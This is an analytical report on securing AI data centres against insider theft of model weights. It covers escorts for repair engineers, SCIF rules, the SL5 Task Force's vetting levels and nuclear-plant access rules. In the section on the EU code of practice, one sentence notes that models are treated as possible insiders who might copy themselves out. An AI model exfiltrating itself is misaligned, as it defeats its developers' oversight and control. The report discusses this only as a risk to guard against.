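MA-4 covers engineers who work over a network. The organisation must approve and monitor their work, use strong authentication, keep records, and close the session and network connection when the job is done. Optional enhancements add approval of each session by a named official, encryption, a review of the logs for unusual behaviour, and a check that the connection has ended.

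The most demanding enhancement, MA-4(3), requires the remote engineer to work from a system with security comparable to that of the machine he is servicing. Alternatively, staff can remove the faulty component from the system and wipe it before he connects. After he finishes, they inspect it for malicious software and wipe it again before putting it back.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows remote maintenance of telecommunications equipment from another SCIF or a neighbouring controlled area, over a protected link. A manufacturer's engineer working from home would not qualify. Microsoft applied the idea of an escort to network access by using "digital escorts", cleared people who entered commands on behalf of remote engineers.

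### The embassy in Moscow

Escorts can only watch what happens in front of them. The best-known example of this limit is the American embassy in Moscow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals, and construction in Moscow began in 1979. Soviet workers built the main building, and Soviet factories cast many of its concrete parts off site, where American inspectors weren't watching.

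American investigators later found listening equipment embedded in the structure. In August 1985 the United States stopped the work and removed the Soviet workers. Officials then spent years arguing over whether to demolish the building. In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, then head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador drawings of the devices, but the United States did not rely on them to make the building safe. American crews removed the top two floors and built four secure floors in their place. The building opened in 2000, more than two decades after construction began.

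More escorts on the site would not have solved the problem, because an escort can't see inside a precast beam. AI developers face a similar problem when a rack arrives largely assembled, because an escort who watches the delivery crew bolt it to the floor learns very little about what is inside.

In December 1987, while the Moscow building was still unfinished, Congress passed a law requiring a security certification for sensitive diplomatic construction abroad. The SCIF specifications still cite that law, and work on a SCIF at an American diplomatic post cannot begin until the State Department issues the certification.

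The specifications also create two jobs that barely exist on an ordinary building site. A construction surveillance technician, who holds a Top Secret clearance and is trained in both surveillance and the building trades, watches uncleared workers and looks for hidden devices. Someone who doesn't know how walls are built would struggle to tell a normal conduit from a place to hide a microphone.

Cleared American guards control the gates. They screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment on the way in and out, and search the site at random for prohibited items. These guards need a Secret clearance, or Top Secret at diplomatic posts. Local guards can help with searches if the cleared American guards supervise them, but uncleared or foreign guards may not enter the site alone.

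Surveillance starts earlier where the threat of technical spying is higher. In the riskier countries, technicians must be present when work begins on areas next to the SCIF. For new SCIFs on overseas sites outside diplomatic control, uncleared workers may install the main utilities while technicians watch. The technicians must observe where pipes and cables cross the perimeter and be present when workers fill in a trench. Cleared Americans do the finishing work, including closing up the walls.

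The rules on materials deal more directly with what went wrong in Moscow. If an item can't be inspected properly, the builders should buy it from an American supplier and ship it securely. They may sometimes buy items locally, but cleared Americans must then pick them at random from the supplier's shelves without revealing what they are for. If a courier loses custody or sight of an escorted shipment, even briefly, the builders must treat it as compromised and may not use it in the SCIF.

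SCIFs inside the United States have looser requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers American companies that use American citizens for design and construction, but it also accepts permanent residents and protected refugees. Other foreigners can work on a SCIF if the accrediting official puts extra safeguards in place. Surveillance technicians are required only if that official asks for them. During renovations, the builders must put up barriers between the construction crew and the part of the facility in use.

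### Replacing the failed board under escort

These rules create a lot of work even when everything goes well, as the example of the failed accelerator board shows. Suppose the cloud provider has chosen to apply all the relevant controls, and its cleared technician knows enough about accelerators to supervise the repair but cannot fix this fault herself.

When the circuit board fails, the provider has already put the manufacturer on its list of authorised maintenance firms and arranged for spare parts. The provider first asks for a cleared engineer, but none is available, so it prepares for an escorted visit.

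The remote administrator moves the work to other machines through an approved, logged session, then disconnects. The technician switches off the faulty server and unplugs it from the network that carries the weights. She locks its drives away, and a colleague confirms this. She also locks the doors of the neighbouring racks and clears anything sensitive from nearby screens.

The engineer arrives with a laptop, a replacement board and a firmware file. A guard checks his identity and records his entry. Under NIST's rules on maintenance tools, staff inspect the laptop for unauthorised changes and check his diagnostic software for malicious code before he uses it. These checks could easily take longer than replacing the board. The provider could instead keep its own diagnostic laptop on site and lend it to him, which would be faster and probably safer.

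The technician escorting an uncleared repair engineer stays with him throughout the repair. She compares the part number with the order, checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and writes down what he does. He tests the board using dummy data, with the drives still out and the network still disconnected. Some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running, so he may have to wait outside while cleared staff run the final test and tell him the result.

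If the old board has embedded flash memory that nobody can wipe with confidence, the safest choice is to keep or destroy it rather than let the technician take it. The manufacturer may want it back to find out why it failed, and may charge for a board it doesn't receive. The provider needs to settle this in the purchase contract, because an argument at the exit is likely to end with someone making an exception. If the provider lent the technician a laptop, it stays on site. If he brought his own, staff must verify that it contains none of the organisation's information before he leaves.

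After the visitor leaves, the technician inspects the server, puts back the drives and reconnects it. The provider then has good evidence that the visitor didn't take the weights. Its evidence that the new board is harmless is weaker, because a valid signature confirms where the firmware came from but doesn't rule out an extra chip.

### Escort hours at a large AI cluster

Boards fail every day at a large cluster, and the number of escorts it needs depends on how often its hardware fails. Companies publish few failure rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 models, gives one of the most detailed counts. The training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Meta attributed about 78% of these stoppages, or about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

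*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly later count for two other Meta clusters with older A100 accelerators. One had 2.34 failures per thousand server-days and the other had 6.50. The Llama 3 figures imply about 3.0, assuming eight accelerators per server. The hardware developers are installing in 2026 is newer than in any of these clusters and may fail more or less often.

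Escort hours per day can then be estimated as:

Escort hours = failures per day × share needing hands-on repair × share repaired by uncleared engineers × hours per visit × escorts per visit

The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- The cluster has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. At the Llama 3 rate, it would have about 37 hardware failures a day.
- Half of the failures need someone to touch the machine. A restart or remote reset fixes the rest.
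- Each visit takes three hours, including entry checks, the repair, testing and exit checks.
- Each engineer has one escort, who watches nobody else.

Only the failure rates come from published data. The other figures are guesses. Doubling the assumed length of a visit, for example, would double the result.

| Share of repairs by uncleared engineers | Escort hours per day at 2.34 failures per thousand server-days | At the Llama 3 rate | At 6.50 failures per thousand server-days |
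|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 55 | 122 |
| Half | 22 | 28 | 61 |
| One fifth | 9 | 11 | 24 |

If an escort can spend six hours of each shift with visitors and works 220 days a year, 55 hours of escorting a day would require about 15 full-time escorts. Eleven hours a day would require only three, but the site would need five to have someone available around the clock. Either number is small for a site with 100,000 accelerators, but it is hard to find cleared people who understand the hardware and are content to spend their days watching someone else repair it.

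Clearing the site's regular technicians would reduce escort hours the most. If they handled four-fifths of the repairs, the operator would need escorts mainly for unusual faults. A rule requiring two authorised people to stay with every engineer could double the hours.

These figures probably leave out some repairs. Meta counted problems that interrupted a training run, so the total may not include a failed fan or spare power supply that didn't interrupt one. The figures also exclude other trades. If 20 uncleared cleaners, plumbers and electricians each spent four hours a day in the data halls, and one escort could watch four of them at a time, they would add 20 hours of escort work a day. Ordinary security staff could do that work.

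Construction could require far more escorts than repairs do. A crew of 200 working eight-hour shifts, with one escort for every ten workers, would need 160 escort hours a day. For a refit lasting months, it would usually be cheaper to build a solid temporary wall between the crew and the running machines, give the crew its own entrance, and use escorts only for the few jobs on the machines' side of the wall.

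## Vetting run by the employer

Escort hours are high because the company that owns the machines has not vetted many of the people who repair the data centre. A company can reduce these hours by vetting more of those people itself, which requires no sponsor or classified contract. Supporters of this approach think developers, cloud providers and landlords can vet and supervise their own staff and contractors well enough to protect model weights, provided they do much more than an ordinary employer does.

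### What employers check today

American employers usually pay a screening company to run a background check around the time they make a job offer. The applicant signs a consent form. The company confirms her identity, searches court records in the places where she has lived, and contacts former employers and any university she claims to have attended. Many employers also compare her name with sanctions lists, and some add a drug test or a credit report. The process generally takes days.

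These searches can miss a conviction because counties keep many American court records, and an employer may search the wrong counties. Most private employers also can't search the FBI's fingerprint records. A standard check covers only the past, and many employers never repeat it, so an electrician who passed in 2024 and fell into debt in 2026 may still have a clean file.

The largest cloud providers describe a similar check, followed by strict limits on who can enter their data centres. The companies wrote these descriptions for customers, and outsiders can't easily verify them. Amazon Web Services says it runs criminal background checks, where the law allows, in proportion to an employee's position and access to its facilities. An employee who needs to enter a data centre must give a business reason and name the part of the site she needs. Authorised staff review the request, and any access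 they grant expires after a set time. An Amazon employee has to apply on behalf of any outside contractor. Visitors show identification, sign in and stay with an escort.

Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for its Azure cloud. Its employees approve each request for access based on need, and limit it to a specific area and period. Visitors' badges open no doors, so visitors can go only where their escort takes them, and the escort is responsible for reviewing their actions. Google says it verifies education and past employment. Where local law permits, it may also run criminal, credit, immigration and security checks, depending on the post.

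The expiry date is probably the best feature of these systems. If an engineer's access ends on Friday, somebody has to ask whether he still needs to be there. The providers' accounts offer less reassurance about the engineer himself, since a business reason shows only that someone wants him on site. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes a similar rule, which limits entry to areas with sensitive data to authorised personnel, but an employer can follow it and still authorise the wrong person.

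AI developers have published more about access through software than about access to buildings. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources such as model weights required approval from more than one person. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections included two-party authorisation for access to weights. However, its policy at the time didn't require those protections to stop insiders working for a state or "sophisticated" insiders. "Sophisticated" insiders broadly meant people with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, which could arguably include a cloud provider's server technician.

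### What Europe and NIST expect

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders. The requirement is in the code's security chapter, which applies to models with what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the act.

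The code's measures against insider threats include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. Signatories also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. Because the code counts models as possible insiders, signatories must run them in isolated environments that make it harder for the models to copy themselves out. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same aim.

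Whether the code covers maintenance staff depends largely on what "might reasonably obtain" means. A technician who opens running servers could be covered even if she has no password. A cooling engineer who spends an hour between the racks probably wouldn't be, unless the developer takes side-channel attacks seriously. The code also lets the developer decide how deep the check goes. One signatory could interview an applicant's former colleagues while another bought a records search, and both could claim to have followed the code.

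American guidance so far has even less on personnel. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft published in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that trusted employees, contractors or administrators could steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models and training data. But they cover only the computing environment, and leave personnel, the building and the site perimeter to a related initiative. They also say that AI data-centre security lacks established standards.

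Two parts of the draft are still useful for vetting. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that makes critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, wait for a person's approval. They also discuss baseboard management controllers, small processors that let an administrator remotely restart a server, change how it starts up or install firmware, independently of its operating system. A vetting scheme that covered only people who enter the building would miss remote administrators who hold the passwords to these controllers.

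*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that NIST treats security as shared by operators, tenants and model owners but focuses on what operators should do. NIST has also included physical and personnel security among the topics of a workshop on AI data centres, so fuller guidance may follow. In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs different ones.

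### The SL5 Task Force's five levels

The most developed proposal for private vetting, from the SL5 Task Force, takes a similar approach. The task force is trying to make it practical for AI developers to protect themselves against the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers at AI developers, data-centre operators, chip makers and government representatives, and one of the working groups deals with personnel.

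Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the Task Force's standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. They wrote it mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. They assume attackers who could match 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, which means it fills in the blanks NIST leaves and adds guidance for AI.

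Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. The level depends on how much access the job gives to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job's duties change. A technician who moves from the warehouse to the data hall may therefore need a new check, even after ten years at the company.

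| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits, fresh screening every 18 months | Non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
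| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems, fresh screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Thiergart and colleagues call the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire for government clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources private employers may lawfully use, so it may never learn about a foreign relative an applicant leaves out.

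The company makes up for some of this by screening everyone again within 18 months. But the interval is only five months shorter at the highest level than at the lowest, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from the interviews, the monitoring and the rules about who may be alone with the machines.

A team of security, human resources and legal staff runs the insider-threat programme and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. New staff can start work before their vetting is finished only if the company adds safeguards to make up for the missing checks. Like an interim clearance, this arrangement carries the risk that managers will come to rely on it when they are short of people.

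### Nobody enters alone

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which may hold protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything they do.

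This is stricter than the ordinary government rules for cleared technicians, who can sometimes work alone. It also requires many trusted staff, because an outside engineer presumably doesn't count as the second authorised person, so each repair visit would occupy two SenL-5 holders. At the 100,000-accelerator cluster described earlier, that could mean about 30 full-time escorts. The weight custodians are SenL-5 holders too, but the company is unlikely to want them to spend their days escorting engineers, so it would probably have to vet a separate group of technicians to the top level.

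The number of SenL-5 posts also depends on how much of the company lies inside a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues put every point of access to the protected network inside a Red Zone, and they expect that network to reach offices in places such as San Francisco. If this rule is read literally, a SenL-4 researcher would need an escort to work at her own desk. A company could avoid this by promoting most of its researchers to SenL-5, but then the top level would no longer be reserved for a few people under close watch.

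A generator yard with no network path to the weights would be a Black Zone, so an electrician could work there without a SenL-5 escort and still shut down the site. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. They also allow a company to adopt fewer of the facility rules if it is more worried about theft than sabotage. A company that did this would need separate rules for its plant rooms.

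### The June revision

The SL5 Task Force updated its standard on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The most important change for this subject is in its *Personnel Screening*, which now describes two paths for vetting people with the most sensitive access.

The Task Force describes two options for vetting staff. The first is a formal partnership in which government officials use their existing powers to investigate people and decide who is trustworthy. The Task Force considers this the stronger option, but it requires the government to take part and may require new legislation. The second is the SenL framework, which a developer can introduce without the government, although the Task Force thinks it would benefit greatly from government information. The Task Force describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of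 research.

In its March text on screening, the Task Force set out the private scheme and added that companies might need to seek government involvement. Its June text puts the government partnership first. So the Task Force, which has done the most to work out private vetting, now presents it as the weaker of two options, though companies can start it straight away.

The revised text no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It also focuses on unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems that work directly with the weights and occupy only part of the Red Zones. A rule that applied only to the enclaves would be far easier to staff. But the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to a Red Zone, so a company that adopted this stricter rule would face the problem of the researcher at her desk.

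### The case for leaving it to companies

The main attraction of vetting run by the employer is speed. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that first needed a new law, a willing agency and a sponsor for each contractor would be unlikely to meet that target. An employer can design its forms, train its interviewers and start vetting its own technicians as soon as its managers agree to fund the work. It can also vet people before it needs them, whereas the clearance rules forbid companies to build up a reserve of cleared staff.

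Private vetting can also cover subcontractors' staff. Thiergart and colleagues want main contractors to pass their security requirements on to relevant subcontractors. A small chiller-repair firm's contract could require the two engineers who normally visit the site to pass the developer's checks, and the firm itself wouldn't need a facility clearance. The firm might still refuse, but agreeing would take much less work than getting a clearance.

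A large supplier may be harder to persuade. A manufacturer whose chips are in short supply has little reason to let every customer question its engineers about their debts and relatives. Developers would have more bargaining power if they agreed on one set of checks and accepted one another's results. They could base those checks on the SenL levels.

Another strong argument for employer-run vetting is that it can cover foreign staff and foreign sites, which American clearances largely exclude. A developer that rents computers in Norway can ask a Norwegian technician for references and interview her, within the limits of local employment law. It may have trouble judging the results, because countries keep different records and allow employers to see different parts of them. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-Americans and overseas offices as an open question.

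Employers can also notice things that an investigator can't, such as a technician who has started coming in at strange hours, quarrelled with a manager or asked for access that the job doesn't require. If something looks wrong, they can move her to other duties the same day without accusing her of anything. This works best for direct employees, because the site's managers know little more about a contractor who visits four times a year than the government would.

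Private vetting would also keep technicians' access out of any dispute between a developer and the Pentagon.

### Whether private checks can stop a state

Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that this is enough, and call private vetting "inherently limited". The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the question of whether companies can reach SL5 without government involvement.

There is good reason to doubt that an employer's own vetting would detect a recruit sent by a foreign intelligence service. A service with years to prepare can give its recruit a real degree, several real jobs and referees who sincerely like him. He has no convictions because he has never committed a crime. A private interviewer would be checking a history that the service had built to withstand those checks. A government investigator might be fooled too, but could at least search intelligence files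 for the name of the recruit's handler.

The draft also creates a conflict of interest. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the facility meets the standard, and the company loses money whenever a rack stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may provide less assurance than government accreditation. An outside auditor could reduce the problem without involving the state, though the auditor would have the same limited access to records.

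Their main answer to weak vetting is dual authorisation, which would require two people to approve operations on the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. They also want at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on weights. Splitting the decryption key is one way to enforce dual authorisation. The system generates a random string A as long as the key K, then calculates B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One custodian holds A and the other holds B. Together they can recover the key by calculating A ⊕ B, but either string alone reveals only the key's length.

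Thiergart and colleagues claim that dual authorisation reduces the risk from a single compromised person, and that this matters more because private vetting is weak, but they don't claim that it fully makes up for the weakness. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a site has 50 SenL-5 holders and each independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for the same attacker.

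Chance of at least one compromised holder = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Chance of at least two = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 9%

Requiring two people cuts the risk by more than three-quarters in this example, but the remaining 9% risk is still high for an asset that a state badly wants. The real reduction could be smaller, because the compromises may not be independent. An intelligence service that has found a way past a company's interviewers can use it again, and its first recruit can tell it which colleague has money problems.

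Rotating the pairs at random makes collusion harder, because two compromised people also have to be assigned to the same job. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs. If the site has about 18 hands-on repairs a day, as in the earlier estimate, and a random pair attends each one, any given pair will work together about once every ten weeks. That delay would hinder a thief who needs to act quickly, but it wouldn't stop a state that has spent years placing two people at the site.

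Dual authorisation also has a gap that matters particularly for maintenance, because it governs commands and a technician can fit a tampered part without entering one. The rule against being alone in a Red Zone is meant to cover this, but it only works if the second person understands what the first is doing. Neither rule does much to protect research ideas, which the draft treats as critical assets alongside the weights, because someone who learns an idea can memorise it and leave.

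### Replacing the failed board under private rules

Under the kind of access rules cloud providers describe today, the failed accelerator board would be fairly easy to replace. An employee of the provider requests access for the manufacturer's engineer, giving the reason, the area and the hours. A guard checks the engineer's identity and gives him a visitor's badge. One escort stays with him until he leaves. This could all happen in an afternoon if the spare part is already there. The provider may know little about the engineer beyond his name and employer.

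Under the Task Force's draft, the preparation starts months earlier. The developer's contract with the cloud provider requires vetting for anyone who services the racks, and the provider puts the same condition in its contract with the manufacturer. The engineer fills in the disclosure form and passes the checks for SenL-3. When the board fails, the administrator has to move the work to other machines from inside a Red Zone, because the protected network has no outside connection. If the company lists the move as a sensitive operation, a custodian also has to approve it.

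The engineer then enters through a pair of interlocking doors with two SenL-5 technicians, who stay with him for the whole repair. His SenL-3 vetting makes it less likely that he is using a false name or hiding a criminal record, which matters because his escorts can't see inside the chips he installs. It doesn't give him any more freedom than a stranger would have.

If the manufacturer's technician came every week, the company could vet him to SenL-5, so that he counted as one of the two authorised people and needed only one escort. But he would have to accept interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on his next job, all for a company that doesn't employ him. He may also service machines for that company's competitors. The manufacturer might well refuse, and the site would then keep using two of its own most trusted technicians to watch him work.

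## Government checks without a clearance

An employer can't search an intelligence agency's files, however often it repeats its own checks. In a middle course between private vetting and clearances, the government would search those files, or give the employer legal authority to request a search of other official records. The employer would normally decide who comes in. This arrangement wouldn't require a classified contract, because it wouldn't give anyone access to classified information. American nuclear plants, electricity companies and police departments already use versions of it for people who maintain their equipment.

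### A tailored investigation for AI staff

Gekker and colleagues mention an alternative to formal clearances in which the government would run only selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for associations with foreign intelligence services. They don't work out the details, but an engineer could consent to the check and supply his name, fingerprints, past addresses and foreign travel. An agency would compare these with what it knows about foreign intelligence officers, their contacts and their front companies, then tell the developer whether it has a concern.

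This search should be quicker than a Top Secret investigation because nobody has to interview the engineer's neighbours or judge how much an old debt matters. It would also find less. For example, it would miss an approach from a foreign service through an intermediary the agency has never heard of.

In a criminal case involving OpenAI, prosecutors allege that an engineer researched how to build a recording device and hid one behind a television in an executive conference room in late September 2026, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that he pleaded not guilty in November. Even if the allegations are true, a search of intelligence files would have helped only if an agency already had information about him.

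It is also unclear how much the agency could tell the developer. If it reports only "a concern", the developer has to decide whether to exclude an engineer without knowing what the concern is. Most security managers would exclude him, so the agency would in effect be making the decision. The best solution is probably for the agency to explain its reasons to a cleared security manager at the developer.

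### What the memorandum and the defence act provide

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 is the closest thing to an official basis for government checks without a clearance. Its partnerships with AI companies may include help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this help would be especially valuable for vetting foreign employees, whose access to models can raise export-control problems.

The memorandum creates no new power to search anyone's records, so the FBI can still generally share fingerprint-based criminal records for employment checks only where a federal or state statute authorises it. Agencies must act within existing law and budgets, and no company can sue to get their help. The 120-day deadline for developing the partnerships fell in early October 2026, and no vetting arrangement under the memorandum appears to have become public.

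The AI security framework in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 is a firmer legal requirement, but it contains less about vetting. The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1513, though Gekker and colleagues cite it as section 1627, apparently its number in an earlier draft. U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework to cover insider threats, but only as part of the risk "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which doesn't include a cloud provider's technicians.

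Other parts of section 1513 could still lead to vetting. The framework must address theft of AI systems, and its strictest requirements for contractors must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Officials could reasonably conclude that this includes checks on the people who service the machines. Ferraro explains that the Pentagon would apply the framework through its procurement rules and its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors. But background checks appear nowhere in the law, which requires the Pentagon to weigh any requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. The law sets a deadline of mid-June 2026 for a progress report to Congress, but none for the framework itself.

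Congress has considered a provision in an intelligence authorisation bill for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover insider threats and clearance decisions, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Such guidance wouldn't by itself entitle a developer to a records search.

According to Mint, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that the technology sector has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. The comparison with nuclear power supports her claim, at least for personnel vetting.

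### How nuclear plants do it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the vetting rule for American nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.56 (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, current to July 2026). The plant's operator runs the checks and decides who gets unescorted access. The federal government supplies the FBI's fingerprint records under section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act.

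The rule covers anyone who wants unescorted access to the plant's protected area. It also covers anyone who could harm safety or security by electronic means, even remotely. A data-centre rule with the same wording would apply to remote administrators as well as server technicians.

Before granting access, the operator must complete these checks:

- It validates the applicant's Social Security number or, for a foreigner, immigration status, and compares the claimed identity with the fingerprint results.
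- It asks employers about the past three years and finds out what the applicant did while unemployed. If an employer doesn't answer within three working days, the operator must find another source.
- It reviews the applicant's full credit history.
- It speaks to referees, who may not be close relatives or members of the applicant's household.
- It reviews the applicant's entire criminal record.
- It arranges a standard psychological test. Anyone with a worrying score must see a psychologist or psychiatrist, as must everyone in the most critical jobs.

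Checks continue after the applicant starts work. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues, passes an exam on it and takes a refresher each year. They must report their concerns. If the official who reviews access has reason to doubt someone's reliability, the official must withdraw that person's access while investigating. Workers must also report their own arrests, and the official must reconsider their access on the day the report reaches him.

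The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For guards, plant operators, network administrators and others in critical jobs, it repeats those checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five. For the most important areas of the plant, managers must reapprove the list of authorised people at least every 31 days. A data centre could cheaply adopt this last requirement to quickly remove access for technicians who have moved to other work.

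### Contractors who move between plants

Nuclear plants depend heavily on visiting contractors. A typical American reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and hundreds of outside workers may arrive for a few weeks. Repeating every check for each visit would take too long, so operators can rely on one another's checks. They can also accept vetting programmes run by contractors or equipment makers, although only the operator can grant access. The operator must normally audit outside vetting services every year, and its contracts must allow unannounced audits.

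Operators also tell each other which workers they have refused. If one plant has denied a worker access, no other plant may let him into its protected area, even with an escort, unless he completes the full initial process. AI developers have no such system, so an engineer turned away by one developer could enter another's data hall the next day as an escorted visitor. A shared list would fix that, but companies would need legal protection before they could safely tell competitors whom they had refused.

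A list like this can also ruin someone's career because of a clerical error. The nuclear rule allows applicants to correct the information about them. Anyone the operator refuses can learn the reasons, submit more information and ask for an independent internal review, but must stay out of the plant until the review finishes. The people who handle the files must pass checks too.

The nuclear rule would need changes to suit model weights. Its main purpose is to prevent sabotage that could release radiation, so the official searches focus on crime and terrorism. Operators report their access records to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which runs the terrorist watchlist. A developer could copy most of the rule's structure, but the rule doesn't require a search for foreign intelligence contacts, which is the check a developer most needs from the government.

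### The proposal to loosen the nuclear rule

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to relax several of these requirements. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would drop the repeat credit checks and excuse supervisors from a formal annual review of workers they see often. Audits would take place every three years instead of every two for operators, and every two years instead of every year for contractors. Operators could escort construction workers instead of putting them through the drug and alcohol programme for construction staff.

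According to the NRC, credit checks are useful when someone first applies, but repeating them adds little because criminal-record updates and colleagues' observations reveal problems more effectively. The NRC cites operating experience but doesn't give figures for how many problems each method found. Even if it is right about nuclear plants, debt may matter more at an AI developer, where a foreign intelligence service could pay a technician to copy something valuable. A data centre would be wrong to drop repeat credit checks on this evidence.

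Another part of the proposal would be an improvement. An operator could reduce how often it repeats criminal checks if it joined a continuous notification service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file. If an arrest is equally likely at any time between two checks, and nobody reports it, the average delay before the operator learns of it is:

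Average delay = interval between checks ÷ 2

That comes to two and a half years for most nuclear workers and 18 months for those in critical jobs. Automatic notification should reduce it to days.

The proposal would also ease vetting at plants whose owners can show that no achievable act of sabotage would succeed, even if no guard or operator intervened. These plants could skip psychological assessments and most of the training in observing colleagues, and would follow the lighter rule in eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, which the NRC wrote for newer reactor types. The same reasoning could apply to a data centre where a hostile engineer would find little to steal or damage.

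The NRC estimates that the whole package, most of which has nothing to do with vetting, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the announcement that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), accuses the agency of simply trying to save reactor owners money. The public comment period was due to end on 27 July, but the NRC extended it in *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The existing rule was still in force in mid-July.

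Vetting run by an employer depends on inspections that check whether operators follow the rules, and the NRC is also cutting these back. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency is retiring its separate inspection procedure for access authorisation, among others, and reducing routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

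### The power grid and police data

Electricity companies follow a lighter rule called CIP-004. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes it, and federal regulators make it mandatory in the United States. It covers people, including contractors, who have access to the grid's more important control systems. The third model, the security policy of the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division, covers anyone who handles data from the division's criminal records, including cloud providers that work for police departments.

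| | Nuclear plants | Power grid | Police data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Identity, work history, credit, references, FBI fingerprint records, psychological test | Identity and seven years of criminal records | State and FBI fingerprint records |
| How often | Every five years, or three for critical jobs | At least every seven years | Every five years recommended, unless the FBI sends automatic alerts |
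| End of access | Managers renew lists for vital areas every 31 days | Within 24 hours of a dismissal or resignation, or by the end of the next day once a transferred worker no longer needs it | Within about a day of leaving the job |
| Who decides | The plant's operator | The electricity company | The police agency or a state official |

These figures for the grid come from the version of CIP-004 that took effect in January 2024. The company must also check every quarter that everyone with access is still authorised. It normally buys the criminal-record search from a screening firm, because the standard doesn't give it access to the FBI's fingerprint records. The state therefore imposes a legal duty, backed by fines that can exceed $1 million a day, but gives the company no information it couldn't have obtained itself. The duty discourages careless vetting, but it doesn't help a company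 that already vets thoroughly to do it better.

The police-data rules are more useful for server technicians and cleaners. Anyone with unescorted access to unencrypted data, or to a secure room where computers process it, needs a fingerprint check. The rules expressly include support staff and cleaners unless an authorised person escorts them at all times. A felony conviction normally means refusal, but the responsible state official can review the case.

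The police agency or the state decides whom to approve, so a cloud provider may have to get the same technician approved in several states. It can avoid some of these approvals by encrypting the data so that its own staff can't read it. An AI developer would find that harder, because its accelerators often have to hold the model weights unencrypted during computation.

### Britain's guards and accredited companies

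In Britain, security guards who work under contract need a licence from the Security Industry Authority (SIA), a government body that checks their identity, criminal record and training. The guarding company can also apply to join the SIA's voluntary Approved Contractor Scheme, under which assessors examine how it is managed and how it screens staff. An approved company can put some guards to work while their licence applications are pending, which gives companies a commercial reason to join but also means that some guards start before the SIA has finished checking them.

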